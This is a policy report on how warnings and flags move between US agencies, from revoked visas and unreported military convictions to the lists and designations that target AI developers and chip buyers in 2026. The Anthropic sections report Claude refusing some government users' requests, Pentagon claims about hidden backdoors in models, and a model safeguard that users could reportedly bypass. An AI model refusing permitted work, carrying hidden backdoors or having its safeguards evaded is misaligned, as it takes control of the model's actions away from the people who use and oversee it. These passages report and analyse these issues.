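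GAO accepted that the 30 people might not be terrorists. State had objected that it acted on uncertain information and that the visa holders were not necessarily even suspects. GAO could not judge for itself because the CIA and the FBI refused to show it the intelligence. INS investigators searched for seven people with revoked visas because Congress had taken an interest. Four were living in the country within the terms of their admission, one had gone to Canada, and the investigators could not find the other two. For most of the rest, INS investigators had not tried to find out who was dangerous and who merely shared a name with a suspect.

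### The conviction the Air Force did not report

On 5 November 2017 a gunman killed 26 people and wounded 22 at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. An Air Force court-martial had convicted him in 2012 of assaulting his wife and stepson. The conviction should have stopped him from buying a gun from a licensed dealer. But the FBI had no record of it, so he passed the background checks and bought four guns, three of which he used in the attack.

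Military rules required the Air Force to send the FBI Devin Kelley's fingerprints once investigators had probable cause, and later to report the outcome of his trial. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report of Investigation into the United States Air Force's Failure to Submit* (2018) identifies four occasions for sending the fingerprints and two for reporting the outcome. The detectives of the Office of Special Investigations and the base police, called the Security Forces, missed these occasions between June 2011 and December 2012. The detectives took Kelley's fingerprints when they first interviewed him, but the cards were still in the case file when they closed the case.

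As a check against this kind of mistake, the Air Force required supervisors to review every case monthly, and they reviewed this one 15 times in 17 months. However, they focused on the computer entries, and the fingerprint cards were in the paper file. They were also checking whether the investigation was sound, rather than looking for missing paperwork. When the case closed, the head of the detectives' office certified electronically that the fingerprints and the outcome had gone to the FBI. He told the inspector general that he had assumed the case agent had sent them.

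The office had five different heads in about four months, and four of its nine agents were on probation at the time. The base police had no formal training on the subject, and three of their investigators each gave a different, incorrect account of the rules. The gunman then served part of his sentence in a Navy prison, which also had his fingerprints. Navy rules required the prison to keep them for identification and not to send them to the FBI.

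Other offices made the same mistake. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Fingerprint Card and Final Disposition Report Submissions* (2017) examines 2,502 convictions from 2015 and 2016. The evaluation ended the month before the shooting. The armed forces had not sent the fingerprints in 24 per cent of the cases, or the outcome in 31 per cent. The gaps were largest in the police units that guard bases. Air Force detectives had failed to send 2 per cent of the fingerprint cards they owed, while the Air Force's base police had failed to send 60 per cent. For the Navy's detectives and base police, the figures were 25 and 75 per cent.

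Survivors and relatives of the dead sued the government. Judge Xavier Rodriguez ruled for them in July 2021, finding that the government had failed to submit information that could have stopped the purchase (Texas Tribune, *Federal judge finds U.S. government inaction mostly to blame for Sutherland Springs*, 2021). He found the government 60 per cent at fault (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *Government Faces Massive Civil Liability for Sutherland Springs Mass Shooting*, 2022). The following February, he awarded $230 million in damages (Texas Tribune, *Air Force ordered to pay $230 million to Sutherland Springs shooting survivors*, 2022). The government appealed, and in April 2023 the Justice Department announced a settlement in principle for $144.5 million.

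Survivors also sued the shop that sold the rifle, but the Texas Supreme Court held that a federal law protecting gun sellers barred the case. The courts therefore made the agency that had failed to send the record pay, rather than the shop that had relied on the background check.

### Unprocessed notices in Massachusetts

On 21 June 2019 a pickup truck towing a trailer collided with a group of motorcyclists in Randolph, New Hampshire, and seven people died. A jury acquitted the driver in 2022, but Massachusetts should have suspended his licence before the crash. Connecticut police had arrested him on 11 May for driving under the influence of drugs, and he had refused a chemical test. Connecticut suspended his right to drive there from 10 June and notified Massachusetts, which had issued his licence, in two ways.

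The electronic notice arrived on 29 May. In *Preliminary Review of State-to-State Communications and Actions Underway*, the state transport department's general counsel and the acting head of its Registry of Motor Vehicles report that the registry's new computer system could not process the notice because the suspension had a future start date (Breen and Tesler, 2019). The system moved the notice to a queue for manual review, but nobody was assigned to review it. The queue held 365 notices of serious offences. All but three duplicated matters the registry had already dealt with, and only the truck driver's called for an automatic suspension. Anyone who had read a sample of the queue would probably have decided it was harmless.

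Connecticut's paper notice arrived on 30 May, according to Breen and Tesler, or on 4 June, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Final Report of the Joint Committee on Transportation* (2021). It joined a large backlog of paper notices from other states. The unit that suspended drivers had been unable to keep up with them, so in 2016 the registry gave the work to its Merit Rating Board, which keeps driving histories for insurance purposes. In about March 2018, the month the new computer system replaced the old one, the board's staff stopped processing the notices and sorted them into mail bins by month of arrival. Five days after the crash, investigators found more than 53 bins in a records room. According to CBS News, they held 45,000 convictions and suspensions.

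MassDOT, the state transport department, then retrieved another 72 boxes of archived notices, some dating back to 2011. Staff checked both sets for serious offences and suspended 1,607 drivers.

The registry's head resigned, and the state hired the audit firm Grant Thornton to find the causes. The firm initially reported breakdowns in several departments at once, according to WBUR's *RMV Still Missed Out of State Notices After N.H. Crash* (2019). In its final audit, the firm blamed a "longstanding policy" of giving out-of-state notices low priority, Associated Press (2019) reported.

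The committee found that the governor's campaign to shorten waiting times at the registry's counters, the "War on Wait Times", had taken staff and attention away from public safety. It also doubted that the auditors were fully independent, because their project leader had written to registry management about the need to align the firm's recommendations with current policy. The campaign plausibly explains part of the failure, since long lines prompt complaints from the people waiting, while unread notices can go unnoticed. But the oldest notices in the boxes were from 2011, and the campaign didn't begin until 2015.

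Massachusetts was failing to send notices as well. State House News Service reported that the registry had not regularly told other states directly about violations and suspensions of their non-commercial drivers. Rhode Island had never sent Massachusetts 22,500 notices. It replied that it had already put the information into a national system, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Audit MassDOT board panel shares blame for RMV problems*. But Massachusetts checked that system only when someone applied for or renewed a licence, normally every five years, so the information was of little use to it. The truck driver's commercial licence, for example, was valid until December 2021, two and a half years after the crash.

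### Five types of failure and what fixed them

A notice can fail in five ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Type of failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Never sent | The airman's conviction | Written steps for the sender, and an outside count against the recipient's records |
| Sent to the wrong unit | Visa cables that went to the FBI's communications centre | Delivery straight to the unit that must act |
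| Received but not processed | Connecticut's notices about the truck driver | A named unit with a daily deadline |
| Processed, but no one had to act | Names on the border list of people already in the country | A written duty to open a case, with the reason for the flag attached |
| Acted on, but without legal effect | Revocations that took effect only when the visa holder left | A change in the law |

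Written procedures, which State adopted in July 2003, made it much less likely to forget to send notices. GAO's *Border Security* (2004) checks a random sample of 35 visas that State revoked on terrorism grounds between October and December that year. Customs and Border Protection, part of the new Department of Homeland Security that had taken over from the INS, received a notice in all 35 cases, usually within six days. State also entered all 35 people in its own list, although in six cases only after the revocation was final. GAO warned against generalising from the sample, because State later added 20 names to the list it was drawn from. Still, this is a large improvement on the earlier 43 missing notices and 64 missing entries.

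The armed forces took much longer. The Department of Defense Inspector General has checked four times what share of required fingerprints reached the FBI. The share was 34 per cent in the 1997 review, 72 per cent in 2015 and 76 per cent in 2017, so about a quarter were still missing after two critical reports. After the shooting, the services added training and supervisors' reviews. The inspector general's *Evaluation of DoD Law Enforcement Organization Submissions of Criminal History Information* (2020) then found all 912 sets of fingerprints it looked for.

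That perfect score overstates the improvement. It covers only people whose crimes led to a dishonourable discharge or dismissal, a much narrower group than before. The convictions date from January 2015 to February 2018, so many fall in the two years for which the inspector general had already told the services to send whatever was missing. The result is good evidence that agencies can fill old gaps when someone gives them a list, but weaker evidence that they now send new records on time.

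Congress responded to the shooting with the Fix NICS Act of March 2018, named after the gun-check system. Federal agencies must certify to the Attorney General twice a year whether they are sending the records needed for gun checks, and draw up a plan for doing so. The Attorney General publishes the names of agencies that fall short, and for the first four years their political appointees could lose their bonuses. The convictions in the 2020 review all predate the Act, so the 100 per cent figure does not show that the law worked.

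Self-certification also has a weakness, since the head of the detectives' office had certified in 2012 that the gunman's records were on their way. Confirmation from the recipient is safer if it comes early. In its 2020 review, the Department of Defense Inspector General asked about two DNA samples that Air Force detectives said they had sent to the military laboratory. The laboratory said that one had never arrived and that it had rejected the other as incomplete. By then, both offenders had left the Air Force, which no longer had the power to take new samples from them.

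The best evidence on notices that go to the wrong unit comes from the 240 visa cases, in which State notified the same agency by two routes. The fax sent directly to the Lookout Unit took one or two days, while the cable sent through the communications centre took 12. In April 2004 the centre that runs the terrorist watch-list tried to do without formal notices. State, the border agency, the immigration investigators and the FBI all had staff there and began to receive each new name at the same time. GAO did not assess how well this worked.

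Extra staff can clear a backlog of unprocessed notices quickly, but they don't prevent another one. In the late summer of 2003, the names of about 5,000 suspected terrorists had yet to be compared with the list of visa holders. The volume of intelligence had quadrupled since 2001 without a matching increase in staff. Two additional employees cleared the backlog by December, but they sent their results to the State Department's visa office in large batches, and the office processed about 260 revocations on just two days. Some of those people could have flown in before their names were sent.

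Massachusetts made more lasting changes. It assigned one unit to check the electronic queue every day and set a target of processing paper notices by the next business day. Programmers changed the system to accept suspensions that start up to a year ahead. The registry also began comparing all 5.2 million of its licence records with the national register, which can catch a suspended driver even if the other state's notice never arrives.

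NBC10 Boston's *While Drivers Cry Foul, Mass. RMV Says Stunning Backlog Is Cleared* reports that staff dealt with the most dangerous drivers within weeks, but the registry needed more than a year to finish the boxes. Most of this account comes from the registry itself. The registry had earlier tried to fix the problem by handing the work to another unit in 2016, but that arrangement lasted only about eighteen months.

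Giving someone a duty to act was harder than delivering the notice. In May 2003 the Lookout Unit adopted a rule to check whether a person was already in the country and, if so, tell investigators. Results were poor at the end of that year. In GAO's sample of 35, the border agency's data suggested that ten people might have been in the country when State revoked their visas. The agency had no record of telling the investigators, by then part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), about three of them. For the other seven, it couldn't show that it had told investigators within three months.

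ICE also ran its own searches, and the results sometimes conflicted with the border agency's. In one case the border agency reported that a man was in the country, but ICE relied on its own search, concluded that he wasn't, and did not investigate. According to the border agency's data, he had been there for more than a year. The agencies also had different lists of people whose visas State had revoked. For the three months, State counted 338, ICE 347 and the border agency 336. Together the lists held 353 names, 33 of which were missing from at least one list.

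In March 2004, after GAO had begun its second review, ICE adopted written procedures for these cases. By then it had identified 64 people from the last quarter of 2003 who might have been in the country, and it opened an investigation into each. Investigators found that some had left, cleared others, and arrested three, all on immigration charges. In June, ICE told GAO it had no specific information that any of those still in the country posed a threat.

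A duty to act therefore got the cases investigated, but ICE took agents off investigations of known threats to do the work. Part of the problem was that ICE often couldn't tell which cases were serious. It said it acted immediately when a person was in the country and in the government's main database of terrorism suspects. That database contained 32 of the 35 people in the sample, but ICE's own search found only six. State then began including the database's record number with each notice so that investigators could look up the reason for the flag.

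GAO later recorded all three of its 2003 recommendations as implemented, relying largely on the agencies' own accounts. The agencies said, among other things, that they had set deadlines for investigating cases and taken steps to reconcile their lists. GAO did not report a third count of revocations.

Better notification could not solve the legal problem, because ICE could not seek deportation on the strength of a revocation that would take effect only on departure. In mid-2004 State and Homeland Security had only an informal understanding that State might change the revocation certificate's wording in individual cases. That December, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act solved most of the problem by making a revoked visa a ground for deportation in itself. State's wording still matters, because the ground applies only once the revocation has taken effect. Under the Act, someone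 who thinks State has confused them with a suspect can contest the revocation in court only as part of a deportation case that rests on the revocation alone.

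## Which lists already flag AI developers and compute holders, and do they agree?

Four kinds of US list name AI developers or compute holders: the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, a Treasury list that restricts investment, and supply-chain-risk designations, which keep a supplier out of sensitive government systems. The lists often differ because officials use each for a different decision, so a company can be on one and not another without anyone having made a mistake.

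### What each list does

| List | Who decides | What they must find | Legal effect | Who learns of it | AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes Treasury | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the organisation acts against US security or foreign policy, or may well do so | Exporters need a licence, which BIS often refuses | Everyone, through the Federal Register | SenseTime, Zhipu |
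| Chinese military companies | Defense Secretary | Ties to China's armed forces or arms industry, and business in the US; courts look for substantial evidence | No Pentagon contracts since June 2026; limits on indirect purchases from June 2027 | Everyone, through the Federal Register | Alibaba, Tencent |
| Treasury investment list | Treasury Secretary, after consulting State and sometimes Defense | Work in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors, or ownership ties to a company that does it; no set standard of proof | Americans may not buy its publicly traded shares or bonds | Everyone, through the Treasury | SenseTime, Megvii |
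| Supply-chain risk, section 3252 | Defense Secretary | A risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and no milder remedy | Exclusion from those systems | The company and Congress; no duty to publish | Anthropic, until a court set it aside in August 2026 |
| Supply-chain risk, section 4713 | Head of any federal agency, for its own purchases | A risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and no milder remedy | Exclusion from the agency's sensitive technology purchases, including as a subcontractor | The company and Congress; no duty to publish | Anthropic |

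The Entity List's standard for listing is close to the reasonable suspicion required to put a person on the terrorist watch-list. BIS can still license sales to listed companies, so the list is less restrictive than its common name, "blacklist", suggests. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 301 licences worth almost $103 billion for sales to two listed Chinese companies, the telecoms firm Huawei and the chip maker SMIC, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*.

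The Pentagon's list limits what the Pentagon may buy and serves as a warning to everyone else, but it doesn't restrict exports. BIS has its own legal definition of a military user, and a company on the Pentagon's list does not automatically meet it.

The lists only partly overlap. SenseTime and Megvii, which sell facial recognition, are on both the Entity List and the Treasury's list. Alibaba and Tencent, which run two of China's largest clouds, are on the Pentagon's list but not the other two. The Pentagon therefore cannot sign a contract with Alibaba, but an American pension fund can own its shares and a chip maker can apply to supply it.

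A company checking a customer usually starts with the government's Consolidated Screening List, a free search tool that combines lists from Commerce, State and the Treasury. The tool has long covered the Entity List and the Treasury's investment list, but not the Pentagon's list. A distributor that relied on it alone could miss the Pentagon's flag on a customer, even though the flag is public.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the only American AI developer publicly known to have received any of the four. It received a supply-chain-risk designation.

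### How the Pentagon designated Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

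That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that a private supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models as essential to national security. Anthropic refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though departments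 that depended on it would have six months. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the supply-chain risk designation and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The paperwork came later, beginning with a four-page risk memo dated 2 March from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter a model during military operations, that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letters on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove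 Anthropic's products.

### How the other agencies followed

The civilian agencies did not wait for any of this. On the evening of the posts and over the following days:

- The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform.
- The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude.
- State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with the company "ASAP".
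- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a pending request to use Claude.
- The Treasury, Homeland Security and Energy Departments cut off access or stopped work within about a week.

The State Department's warnings about revoked visas had sometimes taken weeks to arrive, but the flag on Anthropic reached agencies within hours because the president announced it in public and ordered them to act. The first agencies to act did so before Michael had finished his risk assessment, so they could not tell whether the flag was based on evidence of sabotage or on a failed negotiation. Section 3252 gave Hegseth no power over other agencies' purchases or contractors' unrelated business.

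More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the consequences of doing business with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

By mid-April, after a court had suspended the ban, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws.

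### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given it a hearing first. She also held that Anthropic was not an adversary who might sabotage a system, which is what section 3252 concerns. The company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model.

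Lin also ruled that nine departments and agencies, including the Treasury, State and the Pentagon, acted unlawfully when they ordered an end to their use of Claude. She ruled for five others, including Commerce and NASA, because the evidence did not show that they had made a final decision. Under her order, the Pentagon can still choose another supplier by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the section 4713 designation. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation, citing the ongoing military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

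The decision depended largely on the word "manipulate". According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. The majority also pointed to occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

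Both readings of the statutes can be right, because the statutes are worded differently. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government acted because of what Anthropic said in public, while the D.C. Circuit found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin also held that the company was entitled to a hearing before the government acted, while the D.C. Circuit found prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards sufficient.

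The evidence for the Pentagon's fear of sabotage is weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. Lin's order describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but these involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it.

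Its fear of a refusal at a bad moment is more reasonable. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders can't be sure what a system will do if its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to give the company the same label as a suspected saboteur.

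The label now affects thousands of firms that were not part of the dispute. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, contractors must still keep Anthropic's products out of the defence work that the section 4713 order covers, and may have to certify that they have done so.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was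 likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The Commerce order of June 2026

Commerce restricted Anthropic's models separately because it feared that one of the newer versions of Claude might refuse too few requests, whereas the Pentagon objected that Claude might refuse too many.

In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but with safeguards against misuse, including in cyberattacks. The government came to believe users could bypass a safeguard that stopped the model from looking for software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. According to Mondaq (2026), this was the first use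 of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell which of its users were US citizens, so it switched both models off for everyone. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over losing access. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality.

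Commerce allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on the 30th, ending an 18-day episode. Mondaq's lawyers see it as part of BIS's wider habit of writing to individual companies about new licence requirements. BIS can do this quickly with an "is informed" letter, as it did with Nvidia in 2025. Such a letter binds the company that receives it, but rival suppliers may not know it exists. If BIS told one chip maker to stop supplying Northlake Analytics, another could keep selling to it in good faith.

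### Who may use the strongest models

The partial return on 26 June created an approved list. More than 100 US companies and institutions, many of them Fortune 500 companies, could use Mythos 5 again, according to a source who spoke to The Indian Express. Anthropic described them as organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Many had belonged to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave firms it selected early access so that they could fix flaws in their software. This time, Commerce decided who could have the model without an export licence.

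On the same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It limited the model to a small group of partners and gave the partners' details to the authorities.

Neither the government nor the companies published the criteria. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, complained that nobody knew how officials picked the companies or why they excluded everyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

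The government had some reason to move fast. Drafting public criteria takes time, and a hospital or power company that gets such a model before attackers do can repair its systems first. But a hospital missing from the list could not tell whether officials had rejected it, run out of time or never heard of it. Since an approved list shuts out everyone it doesn't name, the officials who choose need to say how to apply.

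The list of 26 June lost most of its legal force four days later, when Commerce lifted the controls. Early users are still selected through a "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies access to the most advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after and the programme as baffling to people outside the administration.

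The programme is connected to the voluntary review of models under the June executive order. The White House has kept the review's framework private. Officials briefed a handful of invited firms on it and said they would not publish it, according to Semafor. People in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". In October Conner listed as another open question whether a developer that takes part may still share its model with foreign governments.

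Commerce's 90-minute deadline came ten days after Trump signed the order, which a developer will remember when deciding whether to volunteer. Commerce imposed the controls even though Anthropic had shown the government its model before release.

### 879,868 chips for Chinese companies

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's decisions on Nvidia and AMD chips for China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million of them between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). The chips were mainly Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent.

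Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists four buyers that are also on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| Total | 272,000 (31 per cent of all approvals) |

Few of these chips may ever have reached China. Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and the disclosed orders for the largest buyers are marked "not shipped". Nvidia told reporters that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. The approvals are therefore good evidence of what BIS was willing to allow, but not of how much computing power Chinese companies gained.

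One defense of the mismatch is that the two lists serve different purposes. The Pentagon considers whether it should buy from a company with ties to China's armed forces, while BIS considers whether a specific sale of goods, under specific conditions, would harm the United States. Tencent provides games, payments and cloud services to hundreds of millions of civilians, so the Pentagon can reasonably refuse to depend on it while BIS reasonably licenses some sales to it. Commerce also points out that in January 2026 it replaced its presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review.

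This reply explains why the lists may differ, but it doesn't show that BIS judged these sales well. Chips are general-purpose, and the military ties that make the Pentagon wary of buying from a company also affect where chips sold to that company might end up. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether Commerce had done any serious national security review. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* reports that when the administration first allowed the sales, Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected by citing the export control law's stated policy of restricting goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. The Justice Department had recently called the H200 "integral to modern military applications".

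The approvals were a policy choice, not the result of BIS missing the Pentagon's flag, which is public. The Pentagon, State and Energy also normally have a chance to comment on licence applications. Commerce knew which companies were involved. Early in 2026 it showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for the sales, and Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for their views. At Kessler's request, Nvidia's lawyer then joined a call with US agencies to pass on what the Chinese companies wanted, according to the committee's summary of the lawyer's testimony in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It isn't clear whether Commerce changed anything as a result.

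### The university that bought two H200s

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xian does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It has been on the Entity List since 2001, and since 2019 BIS has had a policy of refusing most licences for it. In October 2026 its management school bought two Nvidia H200 chips from a local supplier for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000. Reuters found the purchase in a procurement notice on the university's website (*PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*).

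Two chips alone are no threat, since on the assumptions used earlier they would need about 4,000 years to reach the 10^26 threshold. But the university also signed five contracts this year to rent computing power from Chinese companies. Two of the contracts gave its cybersecurity school seven months' use of servers with eight H200s each, to fine-tune AI models and train them by reinforcement learning. Reuters reviewed 26 Chinese records from 2026 and found other universities and institutes doing the same, several with close links to the defence industry.

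The US lists did not conflict in this case. The relevant one named the university and the policy was to refuse, but the university got the chips anyway. American exporters check the list, but a reseller in Shaanxi province has little reason to and faces little risk if it doesn't. The January rule requires safeguards to keep listed organisations from using the newly licensed chips remotely, but nobody has shown that these chips came from licensed sales. NDTV's *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips* (2025) reports that H200s reached military-linked universities through the grey market before Trump allowed any exports. The purchase shows that the list does not control resale inside China, but not whether the new licences made that problem worse.

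### When a mismatch is policy and when it is a failure

A mismatch is policy when the official who made the later decision knew about the earlier flag, had the authority to decide differently, and had a reason. It is a failure when the official didn't know about the flag, or when nobody carried out a decision already made. By this test, the Alibaba and Tencent approvals were policy, though possibly bad policy, and the university's purchase was an enforcement failure.

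New Matrix, a Chinese company that Commerce approved to assemble Nvidia chips into computers, is harder to classify. Attack of the Fanboy's *Chinese university with military ties buys Nvidia chips despite trade ban* reports that the New York Times found no clear sign of the company at its listed address, and that Chinese records tie its owners to a private equity fund blacklisted in 2024. If Commerce's reviewers knew of the tie and judged it harmless, the approval was a policy decision. If they checked only the company's name and not its owners, they failed to match identities, and checking the same name against more lists would not have revealed the tie.

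Whether the Pentagon and the NSA really disagree about Anthropic depends on which of the Pentagon's reasons one accepts. If the concern is that Claude might refuse a military order, the NSA can sensibly use Mythos to look for software flaws while the Pentagon keeps Claude out of weapons systems. If the concern is that the company might hide backdoors in its models, the NSA should be at least as worried as the Pentagon. Their different purposes would not justify different conclusions about that risk, so one of them would be wrong.

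Outsiders can seldom apply this test, because it requires knowing what an official knew and why they made their decision. Export licence files are confidential by law. The November figures became public only because the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, used a power in the export control law to release them, and they show what BIS approved but not why.

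## Why did a warning about a large chip buyer take so long to reach a public list?

In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, on its internal "no-sell" list. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, about 17 months later. Commerce had been investigating the company since 2024, at least 22 months before the listing.

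Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Megaspeed bought up to $13 billion worth of Nvidia servers and developed data centres across Southeast Asia for Chinese clients such as Alibaba. US investigators suspect that some of the chips went on to China. Megaspeed denies this, and the US has announced no charges against the company.

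Most of the dates below come from testimony to Congress in December 2026, a statement by Singapore's home affairs ministry, and a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, which MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises.

| When | What happened | Who learned of it | Legal duty to pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opened an investigation | BIS | None to warn sellers or Singapore |
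| February 2025 | Singapore opened its own investigation into server purchases | Singapore's police and customs | None to tell the US |
| May 2025 | BIS asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Nvidia | Nvidia had to supply the records and not mislead BIS |
| June 2025 | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list | Some of Nvidia's staff | No general duty to tell BIS or other sellers |
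| 24 June 2025 | BIS checked a Megaspeed site in Singapore, with the chief executive present | Megaspeed and Singapore | None to warn sellers |
| October 2025 | The US investigation became public; Nvidia decided to block sales | Anyone who followed the news, though not necessarily Nvidia's decision | None on Commerce to list Megaspeed, or on Nvidia to tell its customers |
| Late 2025 | Justice asked BIS to pause its work | Justice and BIS | None to warn sellers; secrecy rules may have barred sharing some evidence |
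| 23 November 2026 | Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List | Everyone | BIS had to publish the listing |

### The unopened boxes and the private list

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee about the decision to stop sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia's staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion, but some of the equipment was still in boxes. Huang said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed wanted to keep some of the boxes from being inspected, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list.

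A no-sell list is a seller's private watch-list. It can work much faster than a government list because the seller doesn't need a committee or a standard of proof to refuse a customer. But other sellers can't see it. Nvidia's list did not bind its rival AMD, and it did not automatically stop manufacturers that build and sell servers containing Nvidia's chips. Rivals that pool such lists also risk being accused of organising an illegal boycott.

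Information about the flag also spread poorly inside Nvidia. Huang testified that he learned of the listing only later. In November 2026 Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status Nvidia usually withdraws when a company stops doing business with it, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. It was also unclear who was responsible for compliance. Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) reports that, according to lawmakers, Huang named Teter as the person in charge of export controls, but Teter told them a day later that he wasn't. Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer and set up a board committee on export controls.

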